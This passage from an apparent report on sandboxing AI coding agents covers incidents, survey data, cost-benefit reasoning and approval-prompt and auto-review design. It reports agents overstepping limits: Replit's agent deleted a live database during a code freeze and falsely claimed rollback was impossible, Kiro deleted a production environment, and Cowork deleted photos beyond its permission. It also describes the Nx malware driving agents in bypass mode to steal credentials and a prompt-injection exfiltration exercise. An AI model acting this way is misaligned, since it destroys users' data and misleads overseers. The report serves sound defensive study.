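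Vanlightly describes another agent, Gemini CLI, deleting local files belonging to Anurag Gupta, who was trying out the tool. A sandbox would have protected those files only if they were outside the folder that Gemini CLI was allowed to change.

Isolation does not protect files in folders the agent can reach, as the Cowork case shows. According to Docker, the investor Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organize a family member's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. Cowork deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos. Its commands bypassed the Trash, and Davidov recovered the photos only because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Cowork's virtual machine limits which folders the agent can reach, but does not distinguish between temporary files and photos inside them. Backups and Cowork's option to share a folder with deletion blocked both address this kind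 of accident.

### Credentials stolen through the Nx packages

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects that is installed about 6 million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it to the npm registry, where they stayed available for four hours.

An old GitHub default helped the attackers get in. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx makers' own account, Strumpflohner explains that an attacker proposed a change to the Nx code with shell commands in its title, which an automated check on GitHub executed. The check's access token could write to the repository because GitHub had originally given such tokens write access by default. GitHub made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023 but did not update existing ones, including Nx's. With write access, the attacker could reach the token that Nx used to publish on npm.

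The malicious packages ran a script during installation. It collected environment variables and access tokens, then looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent in bypass mode and had it search for more sensitive files. It then used GitHub's command-line tool to upload the results to a new public repository in the victim's account. According to GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans for leaked credentials, the attackers also added a shutdown command to shell start-up files, so that opening a terminal would turn the computer off.

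Wiz, a cloud-security company, found in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed this way. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of them still valid when it checked. Two days after the first thefts, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. Two-thirds of the affected accounts in Wiz's count belonged to organizations, so a package installed by one employee could expose a whole company's source code.

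The coding agents contributed less to the theft than the publicity suggested. The script took most of the credentials without the agents' help, and Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets among the about 20,000 files that the agents had helped collect. GitGuardian found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the file list the script requested. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its runs, and some runs of Claude Code failed because its bypass mode needed an approval that the user had not given.

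Almost a quarter of the Gemini CLI runs failed because, by default, the agent could not search outside its working folder. Of these incidents, this comes closest to a real-world test of a restrictive default. The default protected people who had not chosen it and may not have known about it. But it restricted only the agent, and the script running the agent kept the developer's full access.

A sandbox's effect on the script itself depends on whether the developer or the coding agent started the installation. If a developer typed `npm install` into an ordinary terminal, the agent's sandbox did not apply. Docker says agents ran the installation in many cases, but neither Docker nor Wiz nor GitGuardian gives a count.

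When an agent does run such an installation inside a sandbox, the write restrictions stop the script from changing the start-up files. Any coding agent the script launches runs in the same sandbox, even if the script passes it a bypass option, and it can do nothing without a connection to its model. The upload is harder to stop. If the allowlist contains only the npm registry, the script cannot reach GitHub and the stolen secrets stay on the machine. But Cursor's current default list includes `github.com`, and a Codex user who approves network access for `npm install` may also give the script that access.

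Once a token has left the laptop, a sandbox there cannot limit its use. GitHub removed the public repositories quickly, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. Most of them stopped working only after GitHub revoked them in bulk.

### A tampered extension that failed by accident

A month earlier, an attacker had inserted code into Amazon's coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces this to a GitHub token in the extension's build system with more access than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the build system automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

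The added code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent when the extension started, according to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A syntax error prevented the call. AWS found no changes to customers' systems, revoked the token and released a clean version, which users had to install.

Without the error, the usual kind of sandbox would have given only partial protection. The attacker's code ran in the editor extension, outside the sandbox that an agent puts around its own shell commands. A sandbox on the command-line agent would have helped if it was on by default and the caller could not turn it off. The second condition matters because malware can easily start an agent in bypass mode, as the Nx attackers showed a month later. Running the whole editor in a container or virtual machine would have confined both the extension and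 the agent, but they could still have used any cloud credentials placed inside.

### Damage done to remote systems with valid credentials

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an application with Replit's coding agent. He declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, and then told him that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway.

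The application, the database and the agent in this incident all ran on Replit's service, according to a Fast Company account quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, so a sandbox on Lemkin's laptop would have made no difference. According to SaaStr, the main problem was that development and live use shared a single database, which the agent could access directly. SaaStr had assumed the two were separate.

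Within days, Replit's chief executive announced a fix that separates development and live databases and limits the agent to the development one. This is also isolation, applied to the data an agent can reach on a server. Replit made the separation the default and planned to move existing applications to it automatically, which GitHub had not done with its token permissions.

A similar incident happened at Amazon in December 2025. Docker, summarizing a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter, says an AWS engineer used Amazon's coding agent Kiro to fix a small bug in a tool for tracking cloud spending. The agent, which had the engineer's operator-level permissions, deleted the tool's entire production environment to rebuild it, taking the tool down for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Amazon called this "an extremely limited event", blamed "a misconfigured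 role" and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

If the role was too broad, a narrower one would have prevented the deletion whether a person or an agent gave the command. A sandbox could have blocked Kiro's connection to AWS, but the agent needed that connection to do its job. After the outage, Amazon required a second person to review access to production systems.

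The Binance theft of October 2026 caused by far the largest loss. In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team, trying to install an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer and the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. These events give limited support to Landymore (2026), who blames AI-assisted programming in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*.

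They next approached another Binance engineer with a fake job offer. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews that ended with a coding test containing malware. On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs Binance's transactions, and emptied the first wallets within four minutes.

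A coding agent did not run the malware in either account, so a coding agent's sandbox would not have covered it. Opening the coding test in a disposable virtual machine, with no folders or credentials from the laptop, would probably have contained the malware, which supports isolating untrusted code in general. Whether tighter limits on the internal AI tool would have protected the wallet developers depends on what access the tool had to their systems. The final step used valid credentials on a remote service, as in the Nx attack.

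Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover all losses from its own money and its emergency fund, so its customers did not have to pay. Nx's victims had no one comparable to cover their losses.

### Incidents that nobody counts

These cases cannot show how likely an individual developer is to suffer a loss. No vendor publishes incident rates per user or per hour of agent use. Docker, which sells sandboxes, counted at least ten public incidents across six tools between October 2024 and February 2026, but that count cannot be turned into a rate without usage figures. A developer who wants to weigh these benefits against the daily inconvenience of isolation therefore has to guess at the risk.

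Many incidents probably never become public. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organizations after the Nx attack, and the vast majority had not known they were affected. The Kiro outage did not become public for two months. Some thefts may leave no evidence. Anthropic warns that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized request.

Public records can also be wrong about the cases they include. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the loss of Lemkin's data as permanent, although Lemkin recovered it. Some of the entry's text is labeled "AI generated".

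News outlets tend to report spectacular failures, which may make agents look more dangerous than they are in ordinary use. They rarely report when isolation works, because a user whose sandbox blocks a deletion just sees an error message and carries on.

### The February 2026 exercise

Controlled tests can show some of what incident reports miss. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, described earlier, Claude Code sent out an employee's AWS credentials in 24 of 25 runs after the employee pasted in a prompt received by email. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably one attack worked once the employee had been tricked into pasting it, not how often employees would be tricked.

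Anthropic concluded that only file and network limits would have worked, because the request came from the user. It added that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

Claude Code's sandbox limits network access once it is on, but the developer has to set up the file limit. Someone who trusts a colleague's email enough to paste in its prompt may also approve a connection to the address in that prompt, so a network limit that an administrator sets in advance is safer against this attack than one the user can waive.

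After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that several of the company's agents read Slack messages. Anthropic added a marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Where a sandbox with network limits still fails

Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, reported flaws in the sandboxes of several leading products. A sandbox that works as intended can still let data out through an approved address, as in the Cowork case described earlier, in which a user's files went to an attacker's account on Anthropic's servers.

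Anthropic closed that route with a second proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic could not make this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer.

The same check would not have stopped the Nx attackers. They used the victim's token to upload the stolen data to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account, then read it there. A proxy that accepted only the user's credentials would have let the upload through. To block it, the proxy would have to forbid certain actions, such as creating a public repository, or the sandbox would have to withhold the token from the installation script.

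If Claude Code had been set to give commands a placeholder credential, the uploaded file would have contained only the placeholder, which the attackers could not have used from their own computers to open the victim's private repositories. The upload could still have succeeded if GitHub was an approved address, because the proxy would have substituted the real token to authenticate the upload.

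## What isolation costs the developer who turns it on

A sandbox makes work for the developer from the first day, while the losses it protects against may never happen. The developer has to install or configure it, then deal with each command that fails because it needs a file, a login or a network connection outside the sandbox. In October 2026 Prasakis published a survey about these difficulties, done for a practicum course at Georgia Tech. The survey is small and informal, but it includes current sandbox users, people who gave up on sandboxes and people who never tried one.

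### Who uses a sandbox, and why others do not

Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of these users, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in an isolated environment, 7 (10.3%) had done so but stopped, and 35 (51.5%) had never done so.

Prasakis recruited through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's course forum and Slack channels. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects adoption among developers in general to be well below 38.2% and warns against generalizing from the results.

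The wording of the question may have pushed the figure the other way. The question used the term "isolation environment", and the current users mostly named separate products, such as Docker Sandboxes or a full virtual machine, so a Codex user whose built-in sandbox was on by default could have answered "never". Seven of the 35 people who answered "never" said their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. Some of those seven may have been mistaken about having a sandbox running, since 59 of the 68 agent users ran Claude Code, which ships with its sandbox off. Prasakis does not report which agents the seven used.

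The 35 who had never used a sandbox could choose more than one reason. Twenty-one had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options, and nine thought the security benefit was not worth the effort for their kind of work. Only four had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult.

Prasakis asked the 33 current and former users which difficulties they had met, again allowing several answers.

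| Difficulty | Respondents, of 33 |
|---|---|
| Setting up settings, shell, tools and logins from scratch | 8 |
| Getting ports, localhost and networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files between the sandbox and the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Initial installation | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |
| Crashes | 3 |
| A sandbox for a different operating system | 3 |
| Usual tools not working inside | 2 |

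No single difficulty affected more than a quarter of the group, and nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. But those nine had kept their sandboxes, so their answers are probably more favorable than those of people who gave up. Six of the seven former users said the security benefit had not been worth the effort.

### What stops working inside the boundary

The difficulties depend on the kind of sandbox. One built into the agent, such as Claude Code's, leaves the developer's tools in place and blocks particular operations. A microVM or container starts nearly empty, so the developer also has to supply whatever the project needs.

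Local ports are a problem mainly for microVMs and containers. To test a web application, a developer usually runs it on the laptop and opens an address such as `localhost:4000` in a browser. If the agent starts the application inside a microVM, `localhost` on the laptop does not refer to the microVM, so the page does not load until somebody forwards the port. Prasakis tried five microVM sandboxes for macOS. Three of them, Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru, required the user to name the ports before starting the sandbox, which is awkward if the agent chooses one later. Docker Sandboxes could add a port while running. Prasakis's own product, SideKernel, forwards new ports automatically, but this also lets a malicious agent expose a harmful service to the laptop.

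Connections out of the sandbox cause more trouble, because a project's tests often need a database on the laptop or a service on the company network. *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution* (O'Shei, 2026) describes how tests fail when the sandbox cannot reach these services, and how the developer is then tempted to add exceptions to the network rules until little isolation remains. The sandbox is still inconvenient at that point, though it no longer offers much protection.

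Logins fail in a microVM because the developer's credentials stay outside it. This keeps them away from an attacker, but the agent and its tools also start without them. According to Docker's instructions for running Cursor's agent in its sandbox, the user must supply an API key or sign in on the first run. Docker then keeps the credential on the host and has a proxy add it to requests. Of the five products that Prasakis tried, only SideKernel reused an existing Claude Code login from the host. Such arrangements add parts that can break. One release of *nono*, an open-source sandbox still in early alpha, interfered with Claude Code logins, according to its project page, and its makers hoped the next release had fixed the problem.

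Sharing files is simple when everything the agent needs is in the project folder. In three of the five products, showing the agent a screenshot or log from elsewhere required the developer to open a second terminal, recall the sandbox's name and type a copy command with both paths. Without a sandbox, developers can paste an image straight into Claude Code, but only SideKernel allowed this. In Microsandbox and SmolVM, file permissions did not carry over to the shared folder, so a script marked as executable on one side might not run on the other.

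In all five products, when Prasakis changed a file on the laptop, a program inside the sandbox did not receive the usual notification of the change. Many development servers depend on that notification to reload a page, so a developer who edits code while the agent works can save an edit, see the old page and conclude that the edit did not work.

Package downloads need a network connection, which is why Cursor now allows nearly 100 domains in advance. Even when the registry is reachable, an installation can fail if the sandbox blocks writes to the package manager's cache of downloaded code, which is often in the home folder. For example, *custom coding agent sandboxing with nono* lists its author's Go caches, which are kept in unusual folders, among the "pain points" of the agents' built-in sandboxes. According to the post, the rules in those sandboxes "break often", and each agent needs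 separate configuration. The developer eventually settled on nono for all of them.

Isolation interferes with version control. Git records every commit and branch in the `.git` folder, which Zed protects because of the scripts stored there, so Zed's agent can edit code freely but needs permission to commit it. Sending the commit to GitHub also requires network access and a credential. When Cursor introduced its sandbox, it added one option to allow Git writes without approval and another to allow network access, leaving users to decide how much isolation to give up.

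Rebuilding a working set of tools takes the most preparation. A developer's laptop usually holds years of compilers, shell shortcuts and editor settings, and a fresh microVM has none of them. Docker's sandbox loads settings stored with the project but not user-level ones, such as those in Cursor's `~/.cursor` folder. Some respondents to Prasakis's survey wanted to prepare one image with all their tools and reuse it. This helps if the project can run on the sandbox's operating system, which is usually Linux. A Linux microVM on a Mac cannot test a native Mac application, for example. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) reports, citing the tool's makers, that nono works on Windows only through WSL2, so a developer who uses native Windows tools would have to move the work into Linux.

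The sandbox sometimes fails to start. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, reports that Ubuntu 24.04's default settings for AppArmor, a Linux security feature, can stop bubblewrap from creating the namespaces that Codex needs. The workaround is to write an AppArmor exception or switch Codex to Landlock. In May 2026, users of Cursor's forum reported a similar failure on Linux, a sandbox that did not start with the standard Mac shell on macOS 26, and failed DNS lookups. Earlier threads there described an agent that could not run tests or use GitHub, and a failed attempt to move files. People come to a support forum when something has gone wrong, so these threads show the kinds of failure but not how common they are.

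NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent's built-in sandbox may lack the system features it needs inside a container and may silently fall back to weaker protection. These problems take time to diagnose, partly because a blocked operation can look like a fault in the project. Without a clear message, the developer and the agent may start trying to fix code that works.

### Speed and the effort of choosing a product

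Start-up time is a small part of the burden isolation puts on a developer. Pillar Security's *your ai agent will run untrusted code now what*, from February 2026, gives start-up times of about 90 milliseconds for Daytona's containers and 150 milliseconds for E2B's microVMs. Both are hosted services, which can keep machines ready, as a laptop usually does not. In Anthropic's comparison of its own products, Claude Code's sandbox adds little delay, whereas Cowork must start a full virtual machine.

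Measurements of the slowdown once a sandbox is running are scarcer. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers. One, on a system called IsolateGPT, reported an overhead below 30% on most of the queries tested, but IsolateGPT separates the third-party applications connected to a language model, which is a different task from confining a compiler. Another paper's system, DeltaBox, cut the time needed to save or restore an agent's state to a few milliseconds. Neither result shows how much longer a developer's build takes inside a local sandbox. Four of Prasakis's 33 users complained that their sandbox was slow, while eight complained about networking.

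Choosing a sandbox may take longer than starting one. Prasakis lists 22 sandboxes for coding agents, including SideKernel. Four run only on remote servers, one local sandbox works only on Linux because it relies on Landlock, and several need Docker or similar software installed first. They also differ in whether they share the host's kernel, which matters for security but means little to a developer who has never had to think about it. Amiet's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares only four products, and a developer would have to know their names to look for such a comparison.

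The products also change quickly. VibeBox, one of six that met Prasakis's requirements for a local microVM on a Mac, published its first code on 7 February 2026 and its last on 18 February. Prasakis followed its instructions on two Macs and could not get it to work. Daytona moved its code into private repositories in June. Eleven of the survey's 35 non-users said they knew of no good options, which is understandable when there are so many products and they change so often.

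Better design can remove some of the work. Prasakis derived 23 tests from the three most common groups of complaints, each checking whether a product had a built-in way to do something, such as keep installed packages after a restart. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, and the other three working products each passed 12. Prasakis built SideKernel and designed and scored the tests, so its tie for first deserves some caution. Docker Sandboxes' seven-test lead over the three weaker products still suggests that much of the inconvenience comes from unfinished products rather than from isolation itself.

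### What Anthropic gave up to make Cowork reliable

Anthropic had some of the same problems with Cowork, even though it controlled the whole product and did not expect users to configure anything. Virtual machine failures led it to move the agent's loop out to the host, which it considers a small loss of security.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine and onto the host, which was a larger concession. The servers were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to it broke the software they depended on. Anthropic now treats them like any other program a user chooses to install. Companies can decide which ones to allow, but the virtual machine no longer confines them.

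Corporate security teams raised a different objection, that they could not monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Many companies run endpoint detection and response software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of attack. This software detects the virtual machine but cannot inspect what happens inside it. When security teams asked why, Anthropic explained that the boundary confining Claude also blocks their monitoring. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that must show auditors what runs on its laptops could reasonably prefer a less isolated agent that it can monitor.

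### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who ignore security advice may be making a sound economic decision, although security specialists often attribute their behavior to laziness or ignorance. Everyone who follows the advice must make an effort every day, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit.

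Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, illustrated this with an attack that affects 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clear up. That averages six minutes per user a year, or 0.98 seconds a day. Any precaution that takes users longer than that each day wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

Real cases gave similar results. Herley estimated that phishing, the theft of passwords through fake websites, cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online. At the minimum wage of the time, 33 cents would pay for less than three minutes a year of studying web addresses. Banks refunded most of the losses, so users who studied addresses would have saved mainly their banks' money. Herley also knew of no evidence that a browser warning about a faulty security certificate had ever saved a user from harm.

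Herley did not conclude that the advice was bad, since strong passwords are better than weak ones. But advisers tend to describe the worst-case harm, while users respond to the average harm, which is 300 times smaller when an attack hits one user in 300. Advisers also don't count the attention each request takes, so requests that are reasonable individually add up to more than anyone could meet.

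Parts of the argument apply well to coding agents. Nobody publishes a rate of harm per user, so a developer who hears that agents can steal credentials cannot tell whether the warning is more like the one about phishing or the one about certificates. The developer also already has passwords, software updates and company policies to deal with.

Other parts of Herley's argument fit coding agents less well. Herley's victims could usually get their money back from a bank, but the Reddit user whose home folder Claude Code deleted could not recover the files. Reading web addresses takes attention every time, while a working sandbox enforces its rules without the user's attention. Herley also compared the effort of all users with the losses of all victims and found the advice wasteful for society as a whole. With coding agents, a precaution may not be worth the effort to the developer but still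 be worthwhile for everybody together, because one stolen key can expose an employer and its customers.

### The calculation for one developer

Herley's condition is that advice should cost less than the harm it prevents. For a single developer deciding about a sandbox, it becomes:

p × r × L > c

The developer gains by adopting the sandbox if p × r × L > c, where p is the chance of a harmful incident in a year without the sandbox, r is the share of that harm the sandbox would prevent, L is the developer's loss from such an incident, and c is the yearly cost of using the sandbox.

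If p is 1%, r is 60% and L is $20,000, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.6 × $20,000, or $120 a year. These values are assumptions, since no published data can supply them. If the sandbox takes two minutes on each of 230 working days, it uses 7.7 hours a year, worth $767 at $100 an hour. On these figures the developer should leave it off, even before counting half a day of initial set-up, which would add $400 in the first year.

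Small amounts of lost time can change the result. A benefit of $120 a year is worth 72 minutes of the developer's time, or about 19 seconds per working day, and a single failed test run can cancel out several days of that benefit. If the sandbox still takes two minutes a day, the developer gains only if the yearly chance of an incident exceeds 6.4%. A developer who holds the keys to a production system might believe their risk is that high, but somebody writing a small website at home probably would not.

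If the incident costs $2 million in total, spread over the developer, the employer and the customers whose data the attacker takes, the expected benefit rises to $12,000 a year. That is more than 15 times the cost, but the developer's share is still $120. In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who makes the decision. (Herley's title applies the word to the effort that attacks and security advice impose on users.) The employer pays for the developer's time and much of the loss, so it can rationally want the sandbox on even when the developer has good reason to turn it off.

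The formula treats a certain loss of $120 a year as equivalent to a 0.6% chance of losing $20,000. Many people would pay more than $120 to avoid that risk, as they do when they buy insurance. That would narrow the gap between $120 and $767, but a developer would have to value the protection at more than six times the expected loss to close it.

### When a sandbox saves time

The cost c can also be negative. An agent that relies on approval prompts stops to ask before running many of its commands, but in a sandbox it can run most of them without asking because the sandbox limits the damage they can do. When Anthropic announced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it reported that its staff had received 84% fewer approval prompts with the sandbox on. Cursor, which described its sandboxes in February 2026, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

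If a developer takes five seconds to answer each prompt, cutting prompts by 84% would save two minutes a day for anyone who otherwise answers about 29 of them. That would offset all the time the sandbox was assumed above to take. A developer who otherwise answers 50 a day would save more time than the sandbox takes, even if no incident ever occurred. The real saving could be larger, because the agent sits idle until the developer returns to the screen and answers.

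Each company was promoting its own feature, and both counted interruptions rather than hours. A developer who avoids 40 approval prompts but spends an afternoon finding out why the tests cannot reach a database has lost time overall. The figures also come from products with different rules about when to ask for approval, so they do not show that Anthropic's sandbox works better than Cursor's.

The time a sandbox saves also depends on what the developer would otherwise use. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of agent misuse, which found that users often had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to files and approving its actions constantly. A sandbox saves a lot of time compared with constant approval, but none compared with unrestricted access, which has no prompts to remove. Claude Code's auto mode has left many users with fewer prompts to remove, because a model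 now answers most of the requests that a person answered in October 2025. A developer who turns the sandbox on today should therefore expect a smaller gain in convenience than Anthropic's staff had.

### Why a cheap option can still go unused

The formula describes someone weighing a decision, but 21 of the 35 people in Prasakis's survey who had never used a sandbox had not considered using one. Ports and missing logins cannot have put them off, because they never encountered those problems. Nine of the 35 said the benefit was not worth the effort and four said sandboxes seemed too difficult, so at most 13 avoided sandboxes because of effort or difficulty.

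Research on defaults offers another explanation. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large American company that stopped requiring new employees to sign up for its retirement savings plan and instead enrolled them automatically unless they declined. Participation was 86% among those hired under the new rule, against about 37% among earlier employees at a similar length of service. Filling in a form takes little effort compared with the value of years of retirement savings, so the effort alone can hardly explain the difference. Many of the new employees also kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had selected, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

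Madrian and Shea considered two reasons for this that also apply to sandboxes. First, people put off a decision when it has no deadline. Typing `/sandbox` in Claude Code takes seconds, but the developer has a failing test to fix now, and the sandbox would be just as useful tomorrow. Second, people tend to read a default as advice. If Anthropic ships the sandbox off, a developer may assume that the company's engineers thought it unnecessary for ordinary work. The seven respondents who considered their agent's built-in sandboxing sufficient may have trusted the vendor's settings in this way, whether or not those settings included a sandbox.

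Even skilled developers with much to lose can leave an old default in place. The Nx team was still using GitHub's old, permissive setting for access tokens when attackers exploited it in August 2025, two and a half years after GitHub changed the default for new projects.

The comparison with retirement plans is limited because a sandbox can disrupt work immediately. An employee who stays in the plan notices a slightly smaller paycheck, whereas a developer who keeps a sandbox on may have a command fail the same morning and can easily turn the sandbox off. A new default would therefore do most for people who had never considered isolation and whose projects run without trouble inside it. It would do less for someone whose tests need the company's internal database. The six former users who found the effort too great had already turned isolation on when it was off by default, then stopped using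 it.

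## Approval prompts and automated review as substitutes for isolation

Coding agents that ship with the sandbox off still try to stop harmful commands by having the user or a second model review actions before they run. These checks spare developers the trouble of using a sandbox, but they don't limit what a command can access once it starts.

### Why approval prompts came first

Approval prompts are easy to build. The harness already handles every tool call, so it can pause and show a prompt without help from the operating system. The same prompt works on Windows, macOS and Linux, whereas OpenAI had to design a separate sandbox for Windows. An approved command runs as if the developer had typed it, so local ports, logins and package caches keep working. The decision stays with the user, who may know things the agent doesn't, such as which database is only a test copy.

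Anthropic tried to limit approval prompts from the start. Claude Code analyzed each shell command and ran harmless ones such as `echo` and `cat` without a prompt, but Anthropic acknowledged that most operations still needed approval.

A prompt usually shows the command and leaves the user to work out its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a proper decision, and some involved both.

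Earlier research on other software gave reason to expect this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recounts that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate.

### What users do with the prompts

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August the figure was 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore compares it with the rate for plans, which Claude Code can present before it starts work and which users reject 39% of the time. Users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design, so the gap doesn't directly measure inattention, but it does show that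 they often object when asked about the work itself.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The first time someone starts bypass mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without checks. Claude Code saves the answer and doesn't show the dialog again. Anthropic does not report how many of these sessions ran in a container or virtual machine, so the share with no protection is unknown.

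Other users write rules that approve commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands by hand, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python or Node, which can run arbitrary code and so give the agent much the same freedom.

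Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost anything. If they are shares of the rule writers, about 24% of active users have such a rule. Even at the lower figure, prompts had stopped protecting a large group of users against the most dangerous commands.

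OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex in bypass mode.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Stepping in can correct a task that is going wrong slowly, but it usually comes too late to stop a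 command that deletes a folder in a second.

A tool that asks for approval of every possible risk may protect its users less than one that asks rarely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests and can read each one carefully with a reviewer who gets hundreds and is likely to approve a malicious command after so many routine ones.

### The test with 1,053 people

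To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

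The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that auto mode had allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have caught 943, barely more than auto mode alone, so human review would have added almost nothing, at least for commands like these.

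The testers' own files and customers were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. They also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. More importantly, the commands were visibly dangerous, unlike an `npm install` that runs a hidden malicious script.

The study also did not compare automated review with a sandbox. That would require measuring damage instead of approvals, because a sandbox lets many dangerous commands start and then limits what they can do. If an agent tried to delete the home folder inside a sandbox, an approval test would count the command as missed even though the files survived.

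Data from real use also support the study's finding, though less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, which could explain part of the gap.

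### How automated review reaches a decision

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned lines of work in a Git project. The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server and proposes a command to delete all those that look old. Anthropic adapted this case from its log of internal incidents.

Claude Code first checks each action against fixed rules, without using a model. A user's rule may allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one covering every `python` command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review. It also allows most file reads and most edits inside the project folder without review. None of these rules covers the branch deletion, so it goes to the reviewing model.

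The model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most commands pass at this stage. If the model flags the command, it reviews the same information again, this time reasoning through the case before deciding. This second review should identify that the deletion is hard to reverse and that the user may have meant only the branches on the laptop.

If the model blocks the command, the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The agent might then delete only local branches or ask the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and returns to approval prompts. In a session without a user present, there is nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run.

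The reviewing model sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad command and keeps instructions planted in a web page or file away from the reviewer. But if the agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. A separate scan checks tool output for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads it.

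### How often automated review is wrong

Anthropic published error rates in March 2026 for the quick check alone and for the full process.

| Review process | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 | Real overreaching actions missed, of 52 | Simulated data thefts missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
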